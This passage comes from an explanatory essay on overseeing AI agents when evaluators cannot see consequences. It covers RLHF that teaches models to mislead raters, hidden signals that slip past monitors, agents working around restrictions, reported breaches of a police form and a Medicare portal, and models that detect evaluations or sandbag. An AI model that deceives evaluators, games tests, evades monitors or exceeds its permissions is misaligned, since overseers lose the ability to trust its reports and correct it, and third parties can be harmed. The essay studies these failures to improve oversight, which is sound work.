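Ordinary RLHF was wrong in all four cases and the belief-aware version in one. The paper attributes the belief-aware version's success in the second row to luck, because the ambiguity was still there, so its advantage is clear only in the two NumPy cases. The experiments confirm the mathematics, but they used simulated evaluators and gave the learner those evaluators' beliefs and exact choice probabilities, which nobody has for a real evaluator.

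The third row is the closest to the water department case. A trusting evaluator takes silence as a sign of success, and the assistant can most reliably produce silence by doing nothing. It stops after Python and appears to have earned 5.5, but its work is actually worth 1.

### When the AI system reports its own results

Lang and colleagues assume that what the evaluator sees depends only on the state of the world and not directly on what the AI system does. This leaves out cases like one they mention, in which an AI system manages someone's savings and falsely assures them that the savings are growing. Such cases are normal in a delegation chain, because the party that did the work, or one further up the chain, also describes how it went.

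The central argument still holds after this change, because it compares apparent value with true value and does not depend on who wrote the log. If the system's report is fully determined by what happened and what the system did, we can treat the report as part of the state of the world, and the theorem applies again.

The evaluator has to be much more suspicious, though, if the assistant can lie. Suppose the assistant in the first CUDA example writes its own summary and can put "CUDA installed" after a failure. This report earns 11 if the evaluator believes it and −5 if the evaluator thinks it conceals a failure, while admitting the failure earns −4. Lying therefore earns a higher rating on average unless the evaluator disbelieves at least 94 per cent of "installed" messages, compared with 83 per cent for silent logs. At 94 per cent, a truthful "installed" earns the same −4 as an admitted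 failure, so the assistant would not improve its rating by succeeding.

Ambiguity also gets worse when a system writes its own report, because it can describe any result in the same words. If it always reports success, the ratings contain no information about results, as in the "hopeless" games of partial monitoring.

A human intermediary can be easier to fit into the model. If the water contractor labels wrong disconnections as "reconnections" regardless of what the AI system does, that habit is part of O. As with partial monitoring, the results stop applying if the contractor changes its labels in response to the AI system's behavior.

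In the model, the AI system also sees everything that happens, but the water department's system does not. It works from the same faulty valve map as everybody else, so it could not deliberately hide a wrong disconnection it didn't know about, though it could still be rewarded for one. Knowing the official's beliefs would help less here than in the NumPy example, because the system cannot avoid a wrong disconnection it does not recognise, however well it understands that the official would object.

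### From a robot hand to written answers

In the first well-known case with real evaluators, reported by OpenAI researchers in 2017, people judged videos of a simulated robot hand that was being taught to grasp a ball. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) recounts that the evaluators sometimes thought the hand was grasping the ball when the hand was only in front of it, and gave it good ratings. The two positions looked the same in the flat video image. This was one anecdote from a simulation, but it showed that evaluators can make this mistake even when the system has no language and no capacity to plan a deception.

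In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether something similar happens with text. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. In the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right, given the passage and the model's argument. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could compare approval with correctness before and after RLHF.

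They used two reward models for the reading task, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and one on general preferences between chatbot answers.

| Task | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
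| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. In the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become lazier.

The programming result shows how this can happen. Evaluators in a pilot study mostly wrote a few simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read, with fewer separate parts, and often passed every test that evaluators wrote, whereas the earlier model's faulty programs typically failed the first test. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the model misled people far less often and became more accurate.

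### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on this experiment and found serious problems in its code. During training on the reading task, the program cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 per cent of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received only the question, the possible answers and the argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the passage.

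Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full text. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas in the original training it had stayed at about 50. When they kept the newer model but again left out part of the text, accuracy hardly rose above chance. Unlike with the original code, though, it did not fall as the reward rose.

Wen and his co-authors replied that the limits were deliberate, because people with little time cannot check long texts either. Their paper does not mention those limits and presents the set-up as standard practice. The critics are right about that, and the reading results are not evidence of what normal RLHF does. The critics tested only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the work with human evaluators. They think the programming result may be inflated too, since the code cut off about a third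 of the problem descriptions, but they did not retrain that model. They also accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

The flaw makes the experiment more relevant in one respect to an overseer with a partial view, because a reward model that never receives the passage is like an official who never visits a flat. But the model being trained was also missing most of the passage, so it could hardly learn to be right and could only get better at sounding right. The repeat with missing text also withheld that text from both models. Isolating the effect of a partial view would require giving the whole passage to the model being trained and withholding it from the reward model. That experiment would match Lang and colleagues' assumptions, but neither team ran it.

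Lang and Forré summarise supporting evidence from experiments with artificial evaluators. In one, the evaluator could not tell whether the AI system had reached a diamond or a ghost, and the system learned to approach the ghost. In another, a language model altered a file without the evaluator's knowledge so that an unfinished checklist appeared complete. Both experiments are better controlled than the one with the robot hand, but their designers created the evaluator's blind spot.

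### Modelling what evaluators notice

Lang and Forré replace possible histories of a computer with *features*, such as whether a program is valid, simple or insecure, because an evaluator does not hold a probability for every history. The evaluator's belief is then a list of how strongly they think each feature is present, and their rating is the sum of the features' values.

In one example, an evaluator rates four pieces of code. Only one contains a security hole, and the evaluator misses it. The ratings are consistent with the evaluator hating security holes, not caring about them, or liking them, so training could reward insecure code.

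Adding a fifth piece of code, with a security hole the evaluator does notice, removes the ambiguity. If the evaluator rates valid code at 1 and valid code with a visible hole at −4 (invented numbers), the hole must be worth −5, and the learner can apply that value to the hole the evaluator missed. The evaluator still misjudges the earlier piece of code, but this no longer matters as long as the learner has accurate information about what the evaluator noticed. More generally, the ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs about the examples vary enough to separate all the features that can occur.

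This is fairly good news for an overseer who can arrange to see a few failures in full. The official would not have to inspect every flat to establish that cutting off a tenant who has paid is bad. But the learner still needs a model of what the official notices, and Lang and Forré admit that nobody has a full list of the features a person cares about. They suggest a richer model that can represent the evaluator's true values and beliefs among many others, a property they call *covering*. Such a model might be built from the internal representations of a large AI model. If the richer model leaves no ambiguity, it gives the right values without anyone identifying the evaluator's exact beliefs. However, the more possibilities it includes, the more ambiguity it may leave. The proposal is theoretical, and they did not test it. Other researchers would change what the evaluator judges, for instance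 by having the evaluator rate the steps of a task, or by simulating the task's consequences before the evaluator rates it.

### Well-meant interference

In all these cases, training pulls the system away from what the evaluator wants. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) asked in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* whether an assistant that fully shared the user's goals would ever withhold information. They call an action *observation-interfering* if another action would have had the same effect on the world and given the user more information. They found three reasons even a perfectly aligned assistant might choose such an action.

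An assistant may hide information from a user for three reasons. First, it may know something it can communicate only by hiding something else. For example, it might remove software versions that will not run on the user's machine from a list, so that the user picks one that will. Second, it may hide a detail to find out what the user cares about, because a choice made without that detail reveals more about their preferences. This reason disappears if the user can tell the assistant their preferences directly. Third, some users make more mistakes when they have complete information, so a shorter report may lead them to a better decision.

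A missing error message is therefore weak evidence about an AI system's aims. In their experimental model, Emmons and colleagues found that when an assistant hid information as a way to communicate, it also destroyed useful information. The assistant's incentive to do this grew with how much it alone knew. An assistant at the far end of a delegation chain may know a great deal that the overseer does not.

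They also prove that a user who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs, meaning that things they think 70 per cent likely happen 70 per cent of the time. The user is less certain than they would be with full information, but not systematically misled. If the policy changes, the user also needs to know the rule by which it changes. The water official would need to know how the AI system picks valves and how the contractor decides what to call a "reconnection", and to hear whenever either changed.

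## What changes when the intermediaries are AI agents?

An AI agent can pass parts of its work to other agents, so the person who set the task may be judging work by agents they never instructed. When Anthropic launched its small model Claude Haiku 4.5 in 2025, it suggested that a larger Claude model could break a problem into a multi-step plan and direct smaller ones. The lead agent writes a brief for each of the others, reads their replies and summarises them for the person. Information can get lost in the briefs, the replies or the summary.

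### One task, briefed and reported

Suppose the water official asks a lead AI agent to prepare the month's disconnection orders without cutting off anyone who has paid. The lead agent divides the work among three others. One lists the unpaid accounts, one matches each account to a valve, and one drafts the orders. The matching agent's brief is "match these 412 accounts to valves at the same address". The brief doesn't mention protecting people who have paid, because the lead agent treated that condition as a job for the agent listing unpaid accounts.

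At 31 addresses the matching agent finds two valves. Its brief doesn't cover this, so it picks the lower-numbered valve each time and reports "412 of 412 accounts matched". The lead agent tells the official that 412 orders are ready and every debt is confirmed. Both statements are true, but some tenants who have paid are about to lose their water because the matching agent picked their valve instead of the debtor's.

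The brief left out the purpose of the task, and the report did not mention 31 guesses. If the matching agent had known that the official wanted to protect paying tenants, it would have had a reason to mention the guesses. The lead agent could have asked which valve served the debtor's flat if it had known about them.

Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, calls these two handovers the briefing leg and the accounting leg. He argues that an agent given an order without the reason for it cannot tell which departures from the wording would serve the purpose. In the accounting leg, he worries about reports that sound like explanations but serve only to get approval. For example, a coding agent might write that it resolved a conflict between two versions of a file by keeping the newer one. A reader cannot tell from that sentence whether the agent is giving an honest account or avoiding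 questions. Adding "because the older one still referenced the removed endpoint" gives the reader a claim to check.

One convention he describes requires agents to state in every completion report what they did not verify. In the water example, the report might then have mentioned the 31 addresses. But the convention works only for checks the agent knows it skipped, and the matching agent may not have seen its choice of valve as a guess.

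### When errors of judgement accumulate

Lumbroso's larger argument is that if an agent succeeds whenever its supervisor approves, it will check its work against its idea of what the supervisor will accept rather than against the task. With several layers, each one works to its own approximation of what the layer above will accept, and the errors build up unnoticed. Unlike the loss of bad reports along a chain, this can happen even if every agent passes on everything it knows.

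Invented numbers can illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose that at each layer, an agent or person works to a standard that differs from the one above it in 5 per cent of cases. Suppose also that these differences are independent and never cancel out, and that nobody rejects the resulting work. The last column adds a final check, against the task itself, that catches four in five failures.

| Layers | Work that fails the original purpose | Still failing after the final check |
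|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 3 | 14% | 2.9% |
| 6 | 26% | 5.3% |

The check helps a lot, but the longer chain still does worse. Length stops mattering only if the check catches everything.

Mathematics comes close to that. Suppose a team of agents writes a long proof in a language that a computer can check. The proof checker, which has no equivalent for disconnection orders, accepts or rejects each step by fixed rules, so an agent gains nothing by persuading the agent above it that a bad step is good. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof, however many agents worked on it.

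A computer could compare each disconnection order with the valve map, but all 31 guesses would pass because both valves are at the address. The purpose was to keep the water on for people who have paid, and testing that requires phoning the tenant or turning on a tap. An official who can do neither can only check the orders against more documents, which doesn't test whether the task was done correctly.

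The accumulation may be less general than Lumbroso suggests. A strict lead agent could hold the others to a higher standard than the official would, and an agent that receives one brief and sends one report has little chance to learn its supervisor's preferences during the job. Lumbroso's argument is strongest when developers have trained the agents on other models' approval, because that can produce the deceptive inflation found in models trained on human ratings.

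Lumbroso does not measure accumulation. His three episodes of successful delegation come from his own work, and he presents them as illustrations, not controlled evidence. He cites experiments on the people at the top of the chain, in which explanations made them more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was right. Being able to check a source or notice an inconsistency helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

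### Why a complete log may not be enough

An overseer who distrusts the summaries could check the logs. An *audit log* lists each action with the agent that took it, the time and the file involved. A *causal trace* links a request to the calls it triggered. Even together, they can record every action without showing whose task each one was part of.

Suppose the same agent has two tasks for the city. The water official wants the disconnection orders, and the finance office wants a file of large debts for an outside debt collector. The agent fetches its documents in parallel, so no trace shows which document goes with which result. The log lists six actions, and both columns on the right are consistent with it.

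| Logged action | Possible history A | Possible history B |
|---|---|---|
| Read the unpaid bills | Disconnections | Disconnections |
| Read the valve map | Disconnections | Disconnections |
| Read the list of seriously ill tenants | Disconnections | Debt collector |
| Read the unpaid bills again | Debt collector | Debt collector |
| Write the disconnection orders | Disconnections | Disconnections |
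| Send a file to the debt collector | Debt collector | Debt collector |

In history A, the agent looked up which tenants were ill so it could leave their water on. In history B, it looked up confidential health information for the debt collector's file and prepared the disconnections without checking who was ill. The official would want to praise the first and stop the second. Six actions can be assigned to two tasks in 2⁶, or 64, ways.

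Mishra and Sharad (2026) prove in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* that this problem is general. They define a *delegation* as a lasting grant of authority from a person or service to an agent. The overseer sees the logged actions, the causal links between them, and details such as the agent and file, but not which delegation each action belongs to. If none of the recorded information depends on how actions are assigned to delegations, two different assignments can produce exactly the same record. Any method that infers the assignment from the record alone must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in at least one.

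The proof follows almost directly from the assumption that the record omits delegations, so its importance depends on whether real logs omit them. Mishra and Sharad found that ordinary audit logs identify only the actor, while OpenTelemetry, a common standard for tracing software, can carry a delegation label but does not define one.

Traces cannot replace the label because they group actions by cause rather than by the delegation that authorized them. An agent may carry out one delegation through several unconnected traces, for instance when it retries a failed step. A single trace can also include work under two delegations if one agent gives another a narrower permission partway through.

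The paper's six-action example has a small mistake. It offers one assignment based on traces and another based on tools, but the two are identical because all three Google Drive actions belong to the same trace. Moving any one action to the other delegation fixes the example, and the mistake doesn't affect the theorem.

"Cannot recover" also means cannot recover with certainty from these records alone. If an investigator opened the debt collector's file and found a column headed "illness", history B would be far more likely. But the investigator would need the file's contents, which many logs omit for privacy, and would have to repeat the check for every doubtful action.

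Mishra and Sharad explain that numbering each session is not enough, because one delegation can spread over several agents' sessions, retries create more sessions, and a flat number does not record which delegation led to which. They propose a gateway between the agents and their tools that attaches the delegation to the record when an agent calls a tool. A shared format, which they call a common information model, then reduces different tools' operations to a few verbs, such as read, write, share and invoke, and records how delegations descend from one another. It also distinguishes an action that had no delegation from one whose record is missing.

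The official could then ask for everything any agent did under the debt collector's task. The gateway can record only the calls that pass through it, and it does not evaluate the intent behind them. Its records would show that an order to close valve 17 came from the disconnection task, but not who lost water as a result.

### Measuring how much of the chain is on record

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes two measures of whether a log shows who was responsible. *Attribution Completeness* is the share of actions for which the log contains the whole chain of responsibility. *Attribution Chain Depth* is the average length of the chain that an auditor can recover. In the paper's example, Agent A gives a task to Agent B, which uses another company's software to fetch sensitive data. The log records B's request but not that A started the task, so the auditor can see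 who fetched the data but not why.

Completeness and average depth can differ a lot. Suppose every valve order passes through four parties: the official, the lead agent, the matching agent and the map software. One log records all four for 60 per cent of orders and only the last two for the rest, so its completeness is 60 per cent and its average depth is 3.2. Another log always records the last three and never the official. Its average depth is 3, nearly as high, but its completeness is zero, and nobody could use it to find out who authorised an order.

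An auditor may also be unable to answer a simple question from a long log. Nian and colleagues point out that if a rule requires approval before an agent sends data outside, and the log has no field for approvals, the auditor cannot tell whether anyone broke the rule. Recording more actions in the same format would not help.

An intermediary might also alter the log before the overseer sees it. The paper ranks levels of protection from weakest to strongest: none, logs that allow only additions, logs whose entries are mathematically linked, and signed records that an outsider can verify. In the paper's tests, checking each action beforehand and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. Speed is therefore a weak reason to leave records out, although storage and privacy may be stronger ones.

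### A false murder tip and a Medicare breach

Two incidents in 2026 show that a record can exist for months before anybody reads it. The reports of both describe an agent acting directly on an outside website, so the incidents are not evidence about long chains of intermediaries.

On the night of 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages for Anthropic. One was a Philadelphia police page with a form for information about an unsolved murder. The model filled in the form with a false recollection of someone "matching the description" near the scene. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic had told the model never to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

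The police system marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and told the police on 7 October. The police looked for it in their own records only after Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

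Both organisations had held the text since July. Anthropic had a log showing that a model had written it, while the police had a form that looked like any other. The spam filter kept detectives from wasting time, but it also removed the most likely way for the police to notice a problem. A detective who followed up the tip might have learned within days that something was wrong with it, though probably not that an AI had sent it.

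The Australian case began a month earlier, on 18 June. Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent working on a health research task got into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent reached both public and non-public files. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting and OpenAI's own account, adds that the agent found a way to make the server run its instructions without a password and reached four government systems in all.

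OpenAI noticed in mid-August, while reviewing old training and test activity. It began the review because its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software, as Fortune (2026) had reported in July. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff read the email the next day and told Australia's signals intelligence agency on 15 September, but did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September.

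| | Philadelphia | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acted | 18 July | 18 June |
| Developer noticed | 72 days later | About 8 weeks later |
| Developer told the authority | 81 days after the act | 84 days after the act |
| Held evidence from the start | Anthropic's logs, police tip records | OpenAI's activity records, possibly the portal's server logs |

Most of the delay in both cases came before the developer noticed anything. OpenAI then spent almost four more weeks investigating before it told the agency, and says it should have shared its early findings sooner. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, thought the disclosure took far too long (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026). *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes emails and texts that show the government was slow too.

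### Accepting liability or asking again

Anthropic's list of prohibitions did not cover the police form, and longer chains give an unforeseen request more chances to pass. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term *zone of indifference* from the study of organisations, where it means the range of orders a subordinate carries out without thinking them over. They argue that safety training and system instructions define that range for an AI agent. If agent A passes a request to B and B passes it to C, each may comply because the request breaks no hard rule. Delegation can also weaken safeguards because an agent that sees only a harmless-looking piece of a task has less reason to refuse it.

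They want agents to question ambiguous requests even when the rules permit them. They also propose *liability firebreaks*, points in a chain where an agent must either accept liability for what follows or return for fresh authority. Irreversible tasks, such as deleting a database or sending an external email, would need stricter firebreaks. The framework is conceptual, so readers have to judge its rules by how they would work in particular cases.

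An AI agent owns nothing, so if it accepts liability, some company has to pay. If one company runs every agent in the chain, a firebreak between them doesn't change who pays. Between companies it could work well, because a firm that pays for its subcontractor's mistakes has a reason to check the subcontractor's work. But someone first has to discover the harm and trace it to the agent. If wrongly disconnecting a tenant's water costs the liable company £200 in compensation, and one in ten cases leads to a successful claim, the expected cost is £20 per disconnection. The company has no financial reason to spend more than that on preventing one. Better attribution records would raise the share of successful claims, but not if the tenant just phones the contractor, gets her water back and never makes a claim.

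Requiring the agent to return for authority would probably have stopped the Philadelphia tip, since submitting a form to the police is much like sending an external email. It might not have stopped the Australian breach, because reading a file changes nothing on the server and could look reversible, even though nobody can undo the disclosure of private data. Somebody has to classify such actions in advance, and the classification will have gaps, just as Anthropic's instructions did.

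How often the agents stop to ask also matters. If the lead agent had to ask before every disconnection, the official would get 412 requests a month and be back to signing orders one at a time. Asking only about the 31 addresses with two valves would be manageable and far more useful. This requires the matching agent to recognise the ambiguity and the lead agent to pass the question to the official instead of answering it.

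An agent may also fail to stop. Fortune quotes Anthropic's finding that most of the unintended actions in its October report were forms of "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task. An agent could work around a firebreak in the same way if it exists only as an instruction. Building the firebreak into the software that controls the agent's tools would be safer, so that the form or payment does not go out until a person has agreed.

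### What is easier to observe in an AI agent

In some respects AI agents are much easier to oversee than people, because their transcripts can be saved and searched. No employer has a record of everything its clerks read and wrote, or could go through one. After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had reached real organisations' systems. It later scanned 481 million transcripts and reported four, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

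Even searches this large mainly find what the searchers are looking for. When Anthropic published its first review on 30 July, the false murder tip had been in its logs for twelve days. The review covered cybersecurity tests, but the tip came from an exercise on ordinary web pages, so it took another two months to find.

The logs also left out part of the cause. All four incidents happened in tests that the same outside partner had built. Anthropic's models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. A transcript can show what a model was told and what it did, but this error was not part of the transcript.

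Developers can also rerun an agent from an earlier point with one detail changed, which nobody can do with a person. One explanation for the incidents was that the models believed they were in a simulation. Anthropic tested this by editing the transcript of one incident to make it clearer that the targets were real. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions, so the mistaken belief cannot be the whole explanation. An inquiry into a human hacker would have to rely on the hacker's own account of what they believed.

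Lumbroso uses the same ability to test agents' stated reasons. Suppose the matching agent records that it chose valve 16 because the valve is labeled "ground floor" on the map. A reader who has only the record would predict that swapping the labels would change the choice. The tester then runs the same model afresh on the original brief, 20 times with the labels unchanged and 20 times with them swapped. If the agent picks valve 16 in 18 of the first 20 runs and 17 of the second 20, the label had little to do with the choice, even though the agent recorded it as the reason.

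This is a better check on a report than reading it more carefully, but it requires the original brief and the same model version and settings. A mismatch may also come from missing context or erratic behaviour. And an agent can pass the check even if its map is wrong. If it follows the map's labels and they are wrong, its reasons are genuine, but the wrong tenant still loses her water.

A department can test a copy of an agent before relying on it, and can apply a fix for one copy to all of them. But copies share the same faults, so a second copy asked to review the first may just repeat its mistake. Tomašev and colleagues also cite research in which advanced models detected that they were being evaluated, or deliberately underperformed, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to real work.

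A simple test would probably be enough for the valve problem. The department could give the matching agent 300 addresses and compare its choices with the right valves. If the addresses resembled the month's orders, about 23 would have two valves. The agent would get 11 or 12 of those wrong if the lower-numbered valve is right half the time. The test might take only minutes to run, but the department would first have to send a plumber to the divided houses to record which valve serves which flat.

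## Which oversight methods work without a view of the consequences?

The water department could send a plumber to survey the divided houses, then test its agents against the correct answers. Many overseers can't send anyone to check, because the action took place in a war zone, on another company's servers or in a patient's home. They can still judge the steps, simulate the results, question the AI system, inspect a few cases or delegate less. Each method requires the overseer to see something other than the full consequences, but a delegation chain can hide that information too.

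### Judging the steps

*Process-based oversight* means judging the steps or the plan of an action instead of its result. Its best-known form in AI training is *process supervision*, in which an evaluator rewards each step of the model's working as well as, or instead of, the final answer. Jonathan Uesato and colleagues proposed it in 2022 for maths word problems. The method suits maths because a reader can check each line of working on the page. Reading every step behind a disconnection order may not be enough, because the official may still not know whether valve 17 serves the debtor's flat.

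Rewarding steps also does not stop a system from using an early step to make a later one look good. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tackle this problem with a change to the training objective. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action that maximises the reward now plus all expected later rewards:

r(now) + γ·r(next step) + γ²·r(step after that) + …

Here γ is a number up to one that makes distant rewards count less. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", deletes every later term and adds a forecast:

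r(now) + approval(now)

The overseer gives each step an approval score, estimating how much it will help later without seeing its consequences. Training adjusts that step using that score alone. The system can still learn long plans, but only plans whose steps look useful to the overseer.

In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming task and then a program to pass them. An evaluator scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the task they covered. As an invented example, suppose thorough and trivial tests both score 1, and the program then scores 0.6 on thorough tests and 1 on trivial ones. Ordinary training rewards the test-writing step with the total, which is 1.6 for thorough tests and 2 for trivial ones, so it favours trivial tests. MONA rewards that step with only the evaluator's score, which is 1 in both cases, so it does not favour trivial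 tests.

Farquhar and colleagues trained the model ten times with ordinary training and ten times with MONA, using identical rewards. The programs from ordinary training scored higher during training but did badly on separate, high-quality tests, where MONA's programs did much better.

Their loan experiment is closer to a delegation chain. A model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary training, the model beat the best score possible without nationality, yet a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality found almost none. The model had learned to describe the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, it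 scored about as well as possible without nationality, and switching the nationality did not change its performance.

MONA depends on the quality of the overseer's forecasts, and an overseer who never sees results may forecast badly. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in a simple grid world by adding random noise to good forecasts. The agent did the task less reliably, but even with a lot of noise, they could find a planning horizon at which it did well without cheating. This is only partly reassuring, because an overseer's errors may be systematic rather than random. An official who trusts a faulty valve map, for example, makes the same error about every divided house. Under MONA, the system would have no reason to plan a cover-up of wrong disconnections, but it would keep causing them.

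Experiments with basing approval on results have been discouraging. When Farquhar and colleagues scored each loan summary by letting a fixed copy of the model finish the job, the hidden nationality signals came back. They conclude that approval must depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer rather than on the results of the agent's action. The official would therefore have to learn forecasting from other evidence, such as the plumber's survey or past disconnections that clerks chose.

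MONA can also fail in a chain when the overseer relies on someone else's forecast. An official who lacks the expertise to score the loan summaries might ask a prediction market to do it. Traders could spot the nationality hidden in the summaries, expect a high score and bid the price up, and the official would then unknowingly reward the system for hiding it there. Farquhar and colleagues describe this case as a principal–agent problem. They also accept that MONA cannot stop a system from cheating within a single step, and that it rules out good strategies nobody understands. They do not recommend MONA for today's systems.

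### Simulating the consequences

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) distrust forecasts for a different reason: the AI system can influence them. A shopping chatbot that wrongly says a television has 8K resolution will get a good rating at the end of the chat, because the customer has not yet unpacked the television.

Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation delays the rating until the consequences of the advice have been simulated. The chatbot gives its advice, and a simulated customer decides what to buy. A second AI model, the *world model*, then simulates what happens next, such as the customer finding that the television lacks 8K. An evaluator then compares the interactions, and training uses that comparison. In the main experiments, the language model Llama-3.1-70B served as both the evaluator and the world model.

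Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots in ten shopping scenarios with 200 people, half using each chatbot. A participant's choice scored 1 for the cheapest suitable product, less for a more expensive suitable one, 0 for buying nothing and −1 for an unsuitable product.

| | Ordinary RLHF | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
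| True value of the choice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The difference in true value is 0.59, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.38 to 0.80. A shop that collected ratings only at the end of the chat would have seen no difference between the two chatbots.

Liang and colleagues argue that a flawed world model does limited damage, because the chatbot's words do not affect the model, so the chatbot gains nothing by distorting them. That protects against manipulation, but the simulated results can still be wrong, so somebody has to check the simulator. In the shopping task, the researchers could check any result against a table of every product's features. A simulator for the water department would probably run on the valve map.

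Suppose one disconnection in ten is wrong and does the tenant 20 points of harm, and checking the flat number prevents the error but loses 1 point. Skipping the check then loses 2 points on average, while checking loses 1. A simulator that treats the map as correct predicts no wrong disconnections, so it shows a loss of 0 for skipping the check and 1 for doing it. An evaluator using this simulated hindsight would train the system to skip the check, even though nobody had misled anyone.

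The department would have to compare some simulated results with real ones to find the fault, and it has no real ones. If it used the results in the contractor's log, the simulator would learn to predict that tenants get "reconnections". Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that processes with many stages may need more elaborate simulations, so their results for one chat and one purchase can't be assumed to hold for a chain of agents.

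Farquhar and colleagues object that hindsight can reward schemes spread over several steps, citing their fixed-copy loan experiment as an example. RLHS and MONA mostly address different failures. RLHS discourages a single misleading answer, but MONA doesn't. MONA removes the incentive to use one step to manipulate the next, a tactic that a simulated outcome may reward. An overseer whose agents both advise people and plan ahead has reason to worry about both failures.

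Simulations that test the AI system itself have a further problem, because the system may recognise them. Pre-release tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) indicate that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Hsu and Arnesen at OpenAI observe that models often recognise a test and guess at its purpose, and occasionally change their behaviour in response (*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, 2026).

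A model's suspicion that it is being tested may matter less than what it thinks the test is for. Hsu and Arnesen found that all six models they compared did worse in safety tests than in similar real use. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for improved or worsened its results, depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) reports a larger effect from adding one line that told the model it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating in that environment fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53. Since the line also hinted at what the benchmark measured, this tentative result may fit Hsu and Arnesen's. Framing also mattered in the Vals targeting test, where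 several models marked the school only when the task was presented as a game.

Models can also mistake reality for a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people's systems during an AISI test in July 2026. In these recreations, the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. In many cases it attacked even though it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people.

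Using real material makes a simulation harder to recognise. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes testing a new model by replaying anonymised conversations from actual use. But OpenAI says that outside evaluators generally cannot get such data, because the conversations are private. Anthropic would face the same obstacle with Claude's work in Maven.

### Asking the AI system what it knows

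When the matching agent picked a valve at 31 addresses, its internal calculations may have marked those picks as guesses. In 2021 Paul Christiano and colleagues described the problem of getting a model to report information it has but leaves out of its outputs, which they called *eliciting latent knowledge*. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains their distinction between two kinds of model. A "direct translator" reports what the model internally represents, while a "human simulator" reports what a human judge would conclude from limited evidence.

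People can label only the cases they understand, and both kinds of model give the same answers on those cases, so the developer cannot tell from the training data which kind they have built. If asked about a house with one flat, both models would correctly report that the order names the right tenant. If asked about a divided house where the model has worked out that the map is wrong, the translator would report an error, while the simulator would report that all is well.

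*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studies part of this problem experimentally. *Measurement tampering* means manipulating several measurements at once so that a task appears to have succeeded. In the paper's best-known dataset, short computer programs try to steal or protect a virtual diamond. Three measurements then check whether the vault contains something as shiny as a diamond, something as hard as one, and an object labelled "Diamond". A program that steals the diamond can also tamper with all three measurements.

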